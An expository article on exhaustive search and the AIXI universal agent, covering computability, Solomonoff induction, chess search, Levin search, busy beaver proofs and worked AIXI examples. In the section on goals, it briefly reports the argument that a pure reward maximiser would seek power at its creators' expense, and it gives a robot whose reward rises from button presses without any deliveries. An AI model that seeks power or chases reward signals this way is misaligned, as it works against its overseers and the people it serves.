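# AIXI and Brute-Force Universal Agents: Strong AI by Exhaustive Search and the Problem of Motivation

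## Two questions about exhaustive search, and the concepts they need

Exhaustive search solves a problem by trying every candidate in a defined set, such as every move in a game or every program up to a certain length, and keeping the one that does best on a stated test. It is the extreme form of brute force, which relies on large amounts of computation rather than knowledge of the problem. The best-known design of this kind in AI theory is AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every environment a computer program could produce.

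Marcus Hutter (2003), the computer scientist who devised AIXI, began *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* from the observation that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, along with the NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. Driving a car or surviving in nature would not become trivial, because these problems are hard even to define well, let alone to write an algorithm for. Chess has a list of legal moves and a rule that settles who has won, so a fast enough machine could follow every line of play to its end. Nobody has a list of everything that can happen on a road, or an agreed way to weigh a minute saved against a slightly higher risk to a cyclist, so a search for the best driver would have no set of cases to run through and no test to apply.

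Hutter traces the difficulty to two gaps. Except in special cases, designers don't know in advance the environment in which a system will operate or the utility function, the rule that scores how well it has done. The first gap raises the question of whether trying everything, with enough computation, could yield strong AI. The second raises the question of whether success would also settle what the AI pursues. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it would not, because it holds that an agent could in principle have "more or less any" final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

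Strong AI here means a machine whose competence across tasks equals or exceeds a human's. The closest current term is human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also discusses in terms of the cognitive tasks a system can do. In an older sense, used by the philosopher John Searle in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), "strong AI" is the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding and other mental states. Searle rejected this claim, using a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. A machine could fail Searle's standard and still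 be as competent as a human, so this section's two questions don't depend on whether he was right.

### Programs, and what no program can compute

A program is a finite list of instructions, such as a line of code that prints the digit 9 a thousand times. To reason about all programs at once, theorists use the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has an endless tape, a head that moves along the tape reading and writing one symbol at a time, and a table of rules that determines what the head does next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest thinking of it as an ordinary computer whose memory can be extended whenever it runs out. A universal Turing machine takes the description of any other Turing machine as input and imitates it, much as the same laptop can run a spreadsheet or a chess game.

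"Try every program" is a meaningful instruction because every program on a universal machine is a string of bits, and one can list strings of bits in order of length. There are two strings of length one, four of length two, and 2ⁿ of length *n*.

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines a sequence as computable if some Turing machine outputs it. The digits of π never end, but they are computable because a short program can print as many of them as we want. The standard example of an incomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the run will ever finish. Running the program gives the answer if it finishes, but waiting alone can't show that it never will, because a program that is still going after a million years might stop a second later.

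No cleverer method works in every case either. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program halts. One could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

An incomputable problem is different from one that merely requires a lot of computation, though the two are easy to confuse when the subject is unlimited computation. A real computer has finite memory, so without outside input it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat from there. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it until one of these happens. But a machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits. Faster hardware can reduce the time needed to run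 through them, but it can't make the halting problem decidable for programs with unlimited memory.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The theory describes an agent interacting with its environment in a loop. In a self-driving car, for example, the agent is the control software. The environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and sends something back, so it includes the road, the other traffic and the car's own brakes. In each cycle the agent issues an action (turn the wheel two degrees). The environment then returns an observation (the next camera image) and a reward, which is a number (1 if the last hundred metres went smoothly, otherwise 0).

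A policy is the rule that picks the agent's actions. "Brake if the light is red" is part of one. A complete policy gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards, not just for every possible camera image. Rewards go only from the environment to the agent. Hutter's reason is that humans will ultimately be the environment the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what counts as good.

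An agent that is unsure of the consequences of its actions can rank them by expected value, which is the average of the possible reward totals, weighted by their probabilities. An action with an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected value of 5, so it ranks above an action that gives 4 for certain. The agent also needs a horizon, the number of cycles over which it adds up reward. If one action gives 1 now and nothing afterwards, and another gives nothing now and 3 in the next cycle, the first is better with a horizon of one cycle and the second is better with a horizon of two. A common alternative to a sharp cut-off is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Genewein and colleagues point out that there is no uniquely right way to weigh near rewards against distant ones in tasks without a fixed end, so somebody has to choose a scheme.

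Hutter uses these terms to state exactly when exhaustive search is enough. The designer must know the environment completely, the environment must contain no chance, and the actions, inputs and lifetime must all be finite. As in the chess case, the designer can then run every possible behaviour against the environment, add up the rewards and keep the behaviour with the highest total. Hutter finds this unremarkable because the unrealistic assumption of a known environment makes the problem trivial.

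An agent in an unknown environment has to learn, and Hutter's figures suggest how little it can learn by repetition. He imagines an agent that takes in something like video, lives for about 2³² (four billion) cycles, and could meet any of 2^65,536 combinations of action and input. Almost nothing will happen to it twice in exactly the same form, so it must generalise, which requires a way to decide which explanations of its past to take seriously.

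### Weighing explanations by their length

The method AIXI uses starts from a measure of simplicity named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists of a thousand 9s, and the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely. The other is random, and the only complete description is to write it out. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* makes this precise as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

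K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* }

where U is a fixed universal Turing machine and *p* ranges over its programs.

Ray Solomonoff, who founded this field in the 1960s, used program length to assign probabilities. His universal prior gives every program that could have produced the data a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter present the result as reconciling two old maxims, Epicurus's to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and Ockham's to prefer the simplest.

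Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program, 100 bits long, prints 01 forever. Another, 110 bits long, prints 01 five hundred times and then only zeros. Both fit the data, with weights of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹¹⁰, so the shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two candidates, the shorter program would have a probability of about 99.9%, and the longer one would have the remaining 0.1%. If the sequence then turned to zeros after the thousandth digit, the shorter program would no longer fit, its weight would drop to zero, and the longer program's probability would rise to 100%.

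Halving a program's weight for each extra bit favors short programs, and it also follows from counting. Suppose one program is 100 bits long, another is 110, and coin tosses choose the bits. Among all strings of 110 bits, one is the longer program and 1,024 begin with the shorter one, because any ten bits may follow it. Coin tosses therefore produce the shorter program 1,024 times as often. The universal probability of some data is the chance that a universal machine fed with coin tosses will print output that starts with those data. It equals the sum of 2^(−length(*p*)) over all programs *p* whose output starts that way, excluding programs that only add unused bits to the end of another.

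Solomonoff proved that forecasts made in this way become accurate in the long run, provided the true source of the data is computable. The expected squared gap between the forecast probability and the true probability of the next bit, summed over all time, is at most ½ ln 2 (about 0.35) times the complexity of the true source, up to a constant. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, that is roughly 35 spread over an infinite future, so the gaps must shrink towards zero. This is a strong result for such a weak assumption, but it applies to a forecaster that only observes, not to an agent whose actions change what it observes.

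One catch is that program length depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes lengths by at most the size of an interpreter, the fixed program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for long strings, but it could reverse the ten-bit advantage in the example above. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, one can build a machine on which its complexity is 1. They ask for a "natural" machine but don't rigorously define "natural". Genewein and colleagues, who defend the prior as derived from first principles and not arbitrary, also allow that the choice of machine may be more than a minor problem in practice.

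K(*x*) and the universal probability are also uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate them for every *x*. Finding K(*x*) would require running all the programs shorter than the best found so far. Some of those will still be running, and determining whether one of them will eventually stop and print *x* is the halting problem. A computer can only keep improving an estimate, lowering its figure for K(*x*) each time a shorter program succeeds, or raising its figure for the universal probability each time it finds another program that fits. The estimates converge on the right value, but nobody can tell in general how close they are.

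### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

The second question needs a few distinctions about goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A chess program may chase the opponent's queen for most of a game, then give up its own queen when the sacrifice forces checkmate. Winning is its final goal, and capturing pieces is an instrumental one. An observer who saw only a few moves could not tell which was which. The same holds for more capable agents, since money and influence are useful for many different ends.

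Reward and utility are also easy to confuse, partly because Hutter in 2003 used "utility" for the sum of future rewards. In later usage, a reward reaches the agent from outside as part of its input, and the agent need not hold any description of what earns it. A utility function is a rule that the agent itself holds and uses to score histories or states of the world. For example, customers might give a delivery robot one unit of reward by pressing a button when a parcel arrives, while a second robot has a utility function that counts the deliveries in its own record. If a child presses the first robot's button all afternoon, that robot's reward rises without any deliveries, but the presses don't affect the second robot's score.

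Mathematically, total reward is one utility function among many. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace expected total reward with the expected value of any suitable function of the agent's history. Part of their motive is safety. They write that a pure reward maximiser would arguably seek power as an instrumental goal, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give. They therefore want a class of agents whose final goals a designer can specify.

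How much this widens the choice of goals is open to dispute. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), hypothesises that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received signal. If he is right, a designer who can choose any reward signal can already express any goal. Theorems specify when a set of preferences can be expressed as rewards, but Wyeth and Hutter note that they typically assume the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Universal agents have to do without that assumption. Even when rewards can express a goal, something other than achieving that goal can trigger them, as in the example of the delivery robot with the button.

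## What exhaustive search costs: chess, Levin search and the busy beaver problem

The goal in chess, unlike in driving, is beyond dispute. So is the goal of finding an answer that passes a given test, or of finding which small program runs longest before it stops. These three problems therefore show fairly clearly how much computation exhaustive search requires.

### Chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that seemed to play chess. Poe concluded, correctly, that a person was hiding inside, partly because he believed no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation, as in Charles Babbage's calculating engine, because each step follows necessarily from the last. But a chess position doesn't determine the next move or the opponent's reply, so he thought only a mind could choose.

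Poe had noticed the branching that makes chess hard, but not that a machine could follow every branch. The mathematician Claude Shannon explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) how this would give perfect play. The machine follows every line to the end of the game, then works backwards. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black has one reply that loses and another that draws. After the second, every reply loses. Black would choose the draw, so the first move leads to a draw and the second to a win for White. Repeating this comparison from the final positions back to the opening gives the best move in every position. The tree of moves is finite as long as a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

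The full game tree of chess is enormous. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) retraces Shannon's estimate of its size. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game lasts 40 such pairs. That makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10^120, lines of play. A computer that followed 10^18 of them every second would need about 3 × 10^94 years to finish. Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the best move for each of the roughly 10^43 possible positions. There are far fewer positions than lines of play because many lines lead to the same position, but the dictionary would still be too large to store.

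Practical chess programs look only a few moves ahead and then score the resulting position, for example by counting the pieces. Shannon distinguished a Type A program, which examines every move to a certain depth, from a Type B program, which examines only the moves that look promising. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made Type A stronger, and most programs today are closer to Type A with some selectivity.

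The best known of those algorithms is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that Black could answer a second move by taking the queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without examining Black's 29 other replies, since one refutation is enough. If the program looks at the strongest moves first, pruning reduces the number of positions to roughly the square root of the full number without changing the result. The square root of 10^120 is still 10^60, so programs had to stop early and guess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

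People draw different lessons from that gap. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, argues that someone who can write a program for an unlimited computer has at least stopped being confused about the problem, as Shannon had and Poe had not. He sees Solomonoff's method of prediction as the same kind of step. A reader called gjm objected that Shannon's method still plays passable chess when it looks only two or three moves ahead, whereas Solomonoff's method, limited to programs short enough to enumerate, would do nothing useful even on a computer the size of the observable universe. Another reader offered the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as a useful cut-down version, but people filled that catalogue with sequences they had thought of rather than by running every program. I think gjm is probably right about the computation required,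 and the reason is easiest to see in a search that does try programs.

### Levin search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method of searching through programs to solve problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Factoring is an example. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes more work than multiplying 83 by 97 to check them.

Running every program in turn would fail at the first one that never stops. Levin's solution was to run them all side by side and halve a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. In phase *i*, the search runs every program shorter than *i* bits from the beginning for 2^(*i* − *l*) steps, where *l* is the program's length, and checks any answer it produces. If no answer passes, the search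 moves on to phase *i* + 1, in which each of these programs gets twice as many steps.

Take the number 8,051 and a toy language with only four programs:

- A, with the code 0, loops forever.
- B, with the code 10, tries 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors, one per step. It would reach 83 after 82 steps.
- C, with the code 110, looks for a square just above the number. It finds that 90² = 8,100, which exceeds 8,051 by 49, or 7². So 8,051 = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Assume that this takes eight steps, including the check.
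- D, with the code 111, also loops forever.

| Phase | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C | Steps for D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | – | – | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | – | 56 |

C succeeds in phase 6, after 112 steps in all. B alone would have taken only 82, so Levin search is slower here. But its overhead doesn't grow with the number to be factored. For the product of 1,000,003 and 1,000,033, B takes about a million steps. C still succeeds on its first try, and if that try still takes eight steps, Levin search again takes 112.

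The general bound follows from the same schedule. Suppose some program of length *l* solves the problem in *t* steps, including the check. It gets enough time in the first phase where 2^(*i* − *l*) is at least *t*, so 2^*i* is less than 2 × 2^*l* × *t*. No code in the language is the beginning of another, so each program corresponds to a different outcome of a series of coin tosses, and the shares 2^(−*l*) add up to at most 1. Phase *i* therefore takes at most 2^*i* steps. Since each phase has twice the budget of the one before, all the phases together take less than twice the last phase's budget. The total is below 4 × 2^*l* × *t*, or roughly 2^*l* times the running time of the best program.

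Levin search tries every program, including every cleverer search method, so it is slower than any of those methods by at most a fixed factor. Hutter uses this to correct a comparison with a cruder schedule, which runs the first program on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on. The cruder schedule includes the phased search among its programs, so it is slower by at most a constant factor. Hutter still recommends the phased search in practice because that constant is large.

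The factor 2^*l* is a constant in the same sense. It doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but for a 100-bit program it is about 10^30. People have applied Levin search successfully to small problems, using carefully encoded programs. For longer programs, the guarantee still holds but has no practical use.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search also depends on a quick way to check answers. Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that don't fit, which matters for agents: there is no quick test of whether a policy is the best one. His 2002 algorithm replaces the check on each answer with a proof that a program always gives the right answer. It starts from a formal specification of the problem, which may itself be a slow program, and runs three processes at once:

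1. The first, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program meets the specification and finishes within some time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
2. The second, also with 10%, calculates the listed time bounds for the input in question and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
3. The third, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest bound so far, first for one step, then two, four, eight and so on, switching to a better program whenever one turns up.

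Its running time on an input *x* is at most

5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

where *t*(*x*) is the proven time bound of any program that provably solves the problem. The constants *d* and *c* depend on that program but not on *x*. For example, the textbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about 2*n*³ steps, and there are known methods that take about *n*^2.81. If some undiscovered method takes only *n*² log *n*, and a proof of this exists, Hutter's algorithm already runs within about five times that bound for large enough *n*, though nobody knows what the method is.

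"Large enough" can mean enormous, because the constant *c* is about 40 · 2^(*m* + 1) · *m*², where *m* is the length of the proof in bits, up to a further factor that Hutter leaves open. A proof of 1,000 bits, which would fit into two lines of text, makes *c* about 10^309. Hutter calls his bounds tremendous and offers the result partly as a warning about the O notation, in which mathematicians drop constant factors, so 10^42 counts as O(1), the same as 1. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) states a bound with no exponential factor, just the running time multiplied by a factor of the order of the proof length squared. The O notation probably hides an exponential factor here, because at face value the bound would give a fast method for every NP-complete problem, since a correct solution to one doubles as a short proof.

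Hutter also writes that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which would include driving.

### The fifth busy beaver number

The searches described so far can avoid getting stuck on programs that never stop. Levin search halts as soon as any program succeeds, and Hutter's algorithm runs only programs with a proven time limit. But a search for the best of all programs has to assess every program, including those that never stop.

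Tibor Radó introduced the standard example, the busy beaver problem, in 1962. It concerns all Turing machines with *n* states (rows in the machine's table of rules) and two symbols, each started on a tape of zeros. Some of these machines run forever. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps any of the others takes before stopping. A machine that runs for more than S(*n*) steps will never stop, so a program that could compute S(*n*) for every *n* would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Some individual values can still be proved, and mathematicians had proved the first four, 1, 6, 21 and 107, by 1983.

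An online collaboration called bbchallenge, most of whose members have no academic post, established that the fifth busy beaver value is 47,176,870 (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). A five-state machine has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule either specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, which allows 20 options, or is left blank, in which case the machine stops when it reaches that rule. With 21 options for each rule, there are 21¹⁰ machines, or 16.7 trillion.

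To avoid checking every machine separately, the proof starts with a machine that has no rules and adds a rule only when the running machine needs one. If the first rule is "move right and stay in this state", the machine moves right forever and never uses its other nine rules. Showing that it never halts therefore covers all 794 billion ways of filling in those rules. The proof also counts machines that differ only in the names of their states as one machine. This left 181,385,789 machines to check.

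A program that detects loops was enough to settle 175,373,810 of these machines, including about 48 million that stopped. A second technique settled 6,005,142, nearly all the rest. It searches for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never stops. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever, even if it never repeats itself exactly. Further programs and shortcuts settled all but 13 of the remaining 6,837 machines.

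Each of the 13 needed its own proof that it never stops. One, known as Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so watching it run would never have revealed the loop. In *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, Xu (2024) proved that another never stops, one that members of the collaboration considered among the two hardest. The computer-checkable version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long, compared with 1,000 bits for the proof above.

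An anonymous contributor, mxdys, completed the proof in 2024 using Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step. The proof runs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, so the number of machines was never the main obstacle. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989 with a search that ran for about ten days. If they had known that no five-state machine stops later than theirs, they could have finished by running every machine up to that point. For the 133 million machines that never stop, this comes to about 6 × 10^15 steps, or a few months of computing on one modern core. But that was what they had to prove. In 2022 the collaboration ran a slightly smaller list of machines up to that limit, and it took new mathematics to prove that the 88,664,064 still running would never stop.

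### Six states

There are 25¹² six-state machines, about 6 × 10¹⁶, which the same method reduces to about 33 billion. That is roughly 180 times as many as for five states, but a large computer can easily handle that many. The remaining difficulty comes from a small number of machines.

One is Antihydra, which bbchallenge identified in 2024. It computes a sequence that starts at 8, in which each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra stops if the sequence has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and Blanchard and colleagues estimate that the probability of the machine ever stopping is a decimal with more than 224 million zeros after the point. This estimate is not a proof, though, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture,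 a problem about a similar rule that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

Machines that do stop can be just as hard to handle. Blanchard and colleagues report one that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. People could show that this machine stops only by proving rules that skip huge numbers of steps at once.

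Work on the six-state problem is still progressing. bbchallenge's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), counted 1,214 undecided six-state machines at the end of February, treating equivalent machines as one. By 30 October, the count in bbchallenge's *BB(6)* was 608, and AI systems had contributed much more than they had to the five-state proof. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's Gemini models to find and formally prove exact shortcut rules for eleven undecided machines that nobody had previously analysed. These rules reduce the question of whether each machine stops to a problem in arithmetic, but all eleven problems remain unsolved.

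Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Radó called the case of four states hopeless in 1963, and the mathematician Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would prove the value for five. The obstacles are firmer for machines with more states. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so a proof of S(25) would have to settle a question that has been open since 1742. A 748-state machine can search for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so they can't establish the value of S(748). A search through all the proofs in ZF, like the first process in Hutter's algorithm, would go on forever without finding a proof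 of that value.

### How long a program can enumeration reach?

If we ignore the halting problem and assume that one operation is enough to generate, run and judge a program, then *N* operations are enough to try every program of about log₂ *N* bits, because there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits.

| Budget | Operations | Longest programs covered | In bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per five-state Turing machine | 1.7 × 10^13 | 43 bits | 5 |
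| One large AI training run (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 88 bits | 11 |
| All computers up to about 2007 | 10^30 | 99 bits | 12 |
| The observable universe since it began | 10^120 | 398 bits | 50 |

*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives the figure for all computers, and the physicist Seth Lloyd gives the one for the universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*. Under quantum mechanics, the maximum rate at which a system can change from one distinguishable state to another is proportional to its energy. One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 operations per second. Lloyd applied limits of this kind to all the matter in the universe over its whole history. His total happens to equal Shannon's estimate for chess, so following every line of play at one operation each would use the entire total.

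These byte counts are very small. The earlier example, a program that prints the digit 9 a thousand times, can be written in Python as `print("9"*1000)`, which is 15 characters, or 120 bits. Going through every string of that length would take as many operations as two and a half billion of the training runs in the table. Growth in computing power makes little difference. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows by about a factor of four per year, which adds two bits of program length each year. At that rate, the largest run would cover 120 bits after about 16 years and would use Lloyd's entire budget after about 155 years.

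Most of the table's assumptions are generous. A real program takes many steps to run, and the six-state machine above takes more than 2↑↑↑5. The table also counts only programs of exactly the stated length, and including all the shorter ones is equivalent to adding one bit to the length. The choice of language could shift the figures in either direction. For example, a language with a built-in command for repeated digits could express the Python example in far fewer bits, but whoever added that command would already be using knowledge of the problem.

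A lucky search could also finish sooner than the table indicates. A search in random order has one chance in a thousand of finding its target in the first thousandth of the list, which would save about as much work as shortening the program by ten bits. It would help more if many programs did the job. If 2^20 different programs of 110 bits all work, a random search will need about 2^90 tries to find one, not 2^110.

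Using a problem's structure helps far more. Sorting 20 numbers by trying every order can take up to 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, while merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 69 comparisons. Adding rules only when needed made the busy beaver search about 92,000 times smaller. The training run in the table produces a model of many billions of bytes without enumerating anything, because each batch of examples indicates which way to adjust the model's numbers.

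No one can be sure in advance how much structure a problem has. Since 1999 computer scientists have generally assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the work needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, however clever the method. 3-SAT is a standard logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values of the variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed refutation produced by an AI model. When the Turkish outlet Tamindir reported on them in *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), no independent scientist had confirmed either proof, and both algorithms were purely theoretical. If the proofs hold up, 3-SAT will turn out not to require exponential search, though it had become the standard example of a problem that does. The table's program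 counts would still be correct, but they would be a weaker guide to how hard it is to find a good program.

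## AIXI: the agent that weighs every computable environment

The searches described so far all began with an exactly specified problem, such as playing chess by its rules or factoring a given number. AIXI begins without any description of its environment, and its definition ignores how much computation the agent would need. Hutter first published it in 2000, combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best actions for an agent that knows how likely each outcome is. Solomonoff's theory supplies probabilities when they are unknown, but only for a forecaster that observes without acting. Hutter put Solomonoff's probabilities into Bellman's equations. He called the agent AIξ, after the Greek letter xi, his symbol for the universal mixture of environments. AIXI is the same name in Latin letters.

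### From a known environment to an unknown one

Hutter builds up to AIXI in three stages, starting with a deterministic environment that the agent knows completely. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which earns a little, or climb, which earns nothing. In the cycle after a climb, it slides down whichever action it chooses, earning 16 times as much as resting at the bottom would earn in that cycle. All the rewards halve with every cycle.

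Suppose the agent has two cycles left and resting in the first earns 2. Resting in both cycles earns 2 + 1 = 3, and resting first and then climbing earns 2. Climbing first earns 0 + 16 = 16, whatever the agent does next. The agent compares all four plans and climbs. With *m* cycles left there would be 2^*m* plans, so this is the same kind of exhaustive search as in chess.

In the next stage the environment involves chance, but the agent knows the probabilities. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head turns up half the time, so guessing 1 wins 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for guessing 0 or 2.

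Over several cycles, the agent also has to allow for what it will find out on the way. Suppose a lamp lights up red or green with equal probability, and the agent then earns 10 by pressing the button of the same colour. An agent that fixes its plan in advance earns 5 on average, while one that waits for the lamp earns 10. A correct calculation therefore finds the best action separately for each colour, and only then averages over the colours. With *e* for a percept, which is an observation together with its reward *r*, the general rule is:

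V(*h*) = max(*a*) Σ(*e*) μ(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + V(*h*, *a*, *e*)]

Here *h* is the history so far, V(*h*) is the highest expected reward the agent can still earn, and μ(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the known probability of percept *e* after action *a*. The notation max(*a*) means the largest value over all actions, and Σ(*e*) means the sum over all percepts. V is zero after the last cycle, so the agent can work backwards from there. Computer scientists call this rule expectimax. Shannon's chess machine also works backwards, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, whereas expectimax averages over all possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities.

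Hutter points out that the probabilities can mean two things. The environment may be random, or it may be fixed while the agent is unsure which of several possible environments it is in. The calculation is the same in both cases.

AIXI relies on the second reading because nobody knows μ in the last stage. Hutter replaces μ with ξ, Solomonoff's universal prior. The only change is that each program is now a possible environment, so it receives the agent's actions as input.

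### The formula, from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. If *k* is the current cycle and *m* the last one, the agent's action is:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*e*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*e*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−length(*q*))

where *q* ranges over all programs for which U(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *e*₁…*e*ₘ, and "arg max" means the action that gives the maximum.

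The innermost part is the sum over programs at the right-hand end. The agent feeds each program the actions it has already taken, followed by actions it might take. It counts the program only if the output matches every percept received so far and the future percepts the agent is considering. AIXI learns only by permanently excluding programs that got a past percept wrong.

Each remaining program contributes 2^(−length(*q*)), the same weight as at the start. Its share of the total grows only because other programs drop out. The square brackets contain the rewards from the current cycle to the horizon. Past rewards aren't in this sum and matter only as evidence about which program is the environment. To the left of the brackets, maxima over actions alternate with sums over percepts, for the reason shown in the lamp example. The agent takes the action with the highest result, receives a real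 percept, and repeats the calculation.

All these programs are deterministic, yet together they cover random environments. A program that simulates coin tosses can store the results in its code, one bit per toss. Storing *n* results makes the program *n* bits longer, which multiplies its weight by 2^-*n*, the probability of that series of results with a fair coin.

Hutter's only assumption about the environment is that some computable probability distribution generates it. Genewein and colleagues note that this assumption covers every physically possible environment if a Turing machine can simulate all physical processes. Most researchers accept that conjecture, though the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on incomputable physics.

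The designer still has to choose a universal machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and a horizon. Hutter regarded only the horizon as an important choice, although some universal machines produce priors that make AIXI fail badly. Someone also has to decide what earns reward, because the formula specifies only how to pursue it in an unknown world. Legg and Hutter describe the agent's goal as fixed in a narrow sense, because it always maximises reward, and flexible in a broad sense, because the reward could come from winning a game or solving a puzzle.

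### Two buttons

A small example shows the formula at work. An agent has a left and a right button, each press pays 1 or nothing, and the horizon is one press. Assume that only three programs could be the environment:

- A, 10 bits long, always pays for left.
- B, 12 bits long, always pays for right.
- C, 13 bits long, pays for left on the first press and for right on every later press.

A is two bits shorter than B and three bits shorter than C, so their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1. Dividing by the total of 11 turns them into probabilities. Left gives a reward on the first press under A and C, so its expected value is 9/11. Right gives one only under B, so its expected value is 2/11.

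| Presses so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 | 9/11 | 2/11 |
| Left paid | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Left paid, then left didn't | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent presses left. If this pays, it rules out B, which leaves A with a probability of 8/9, and the agent presses left again. If the second press pays nothing, it rules out A too, so only C remains and the agent switches to the right button. If the second press pays, it rules out C instead, and the agent stays with left forever.

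An agent with a horizon of one press never presses a button just to learn something. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.6, while the right button gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the programs for these two possibilities are equally long. The first press of the right button has an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that looks one press ahead chooses left. An agent that looks two presses ahead compares totals. Pressing left twice gives 1.2. Pressing right first gives 0.5 on average, and the next press gives 0.8 on average because the agent can stay with right if it gave 1 or switch to left if it gave 0. The expected total is 1.3, so this agent tries the right button first.

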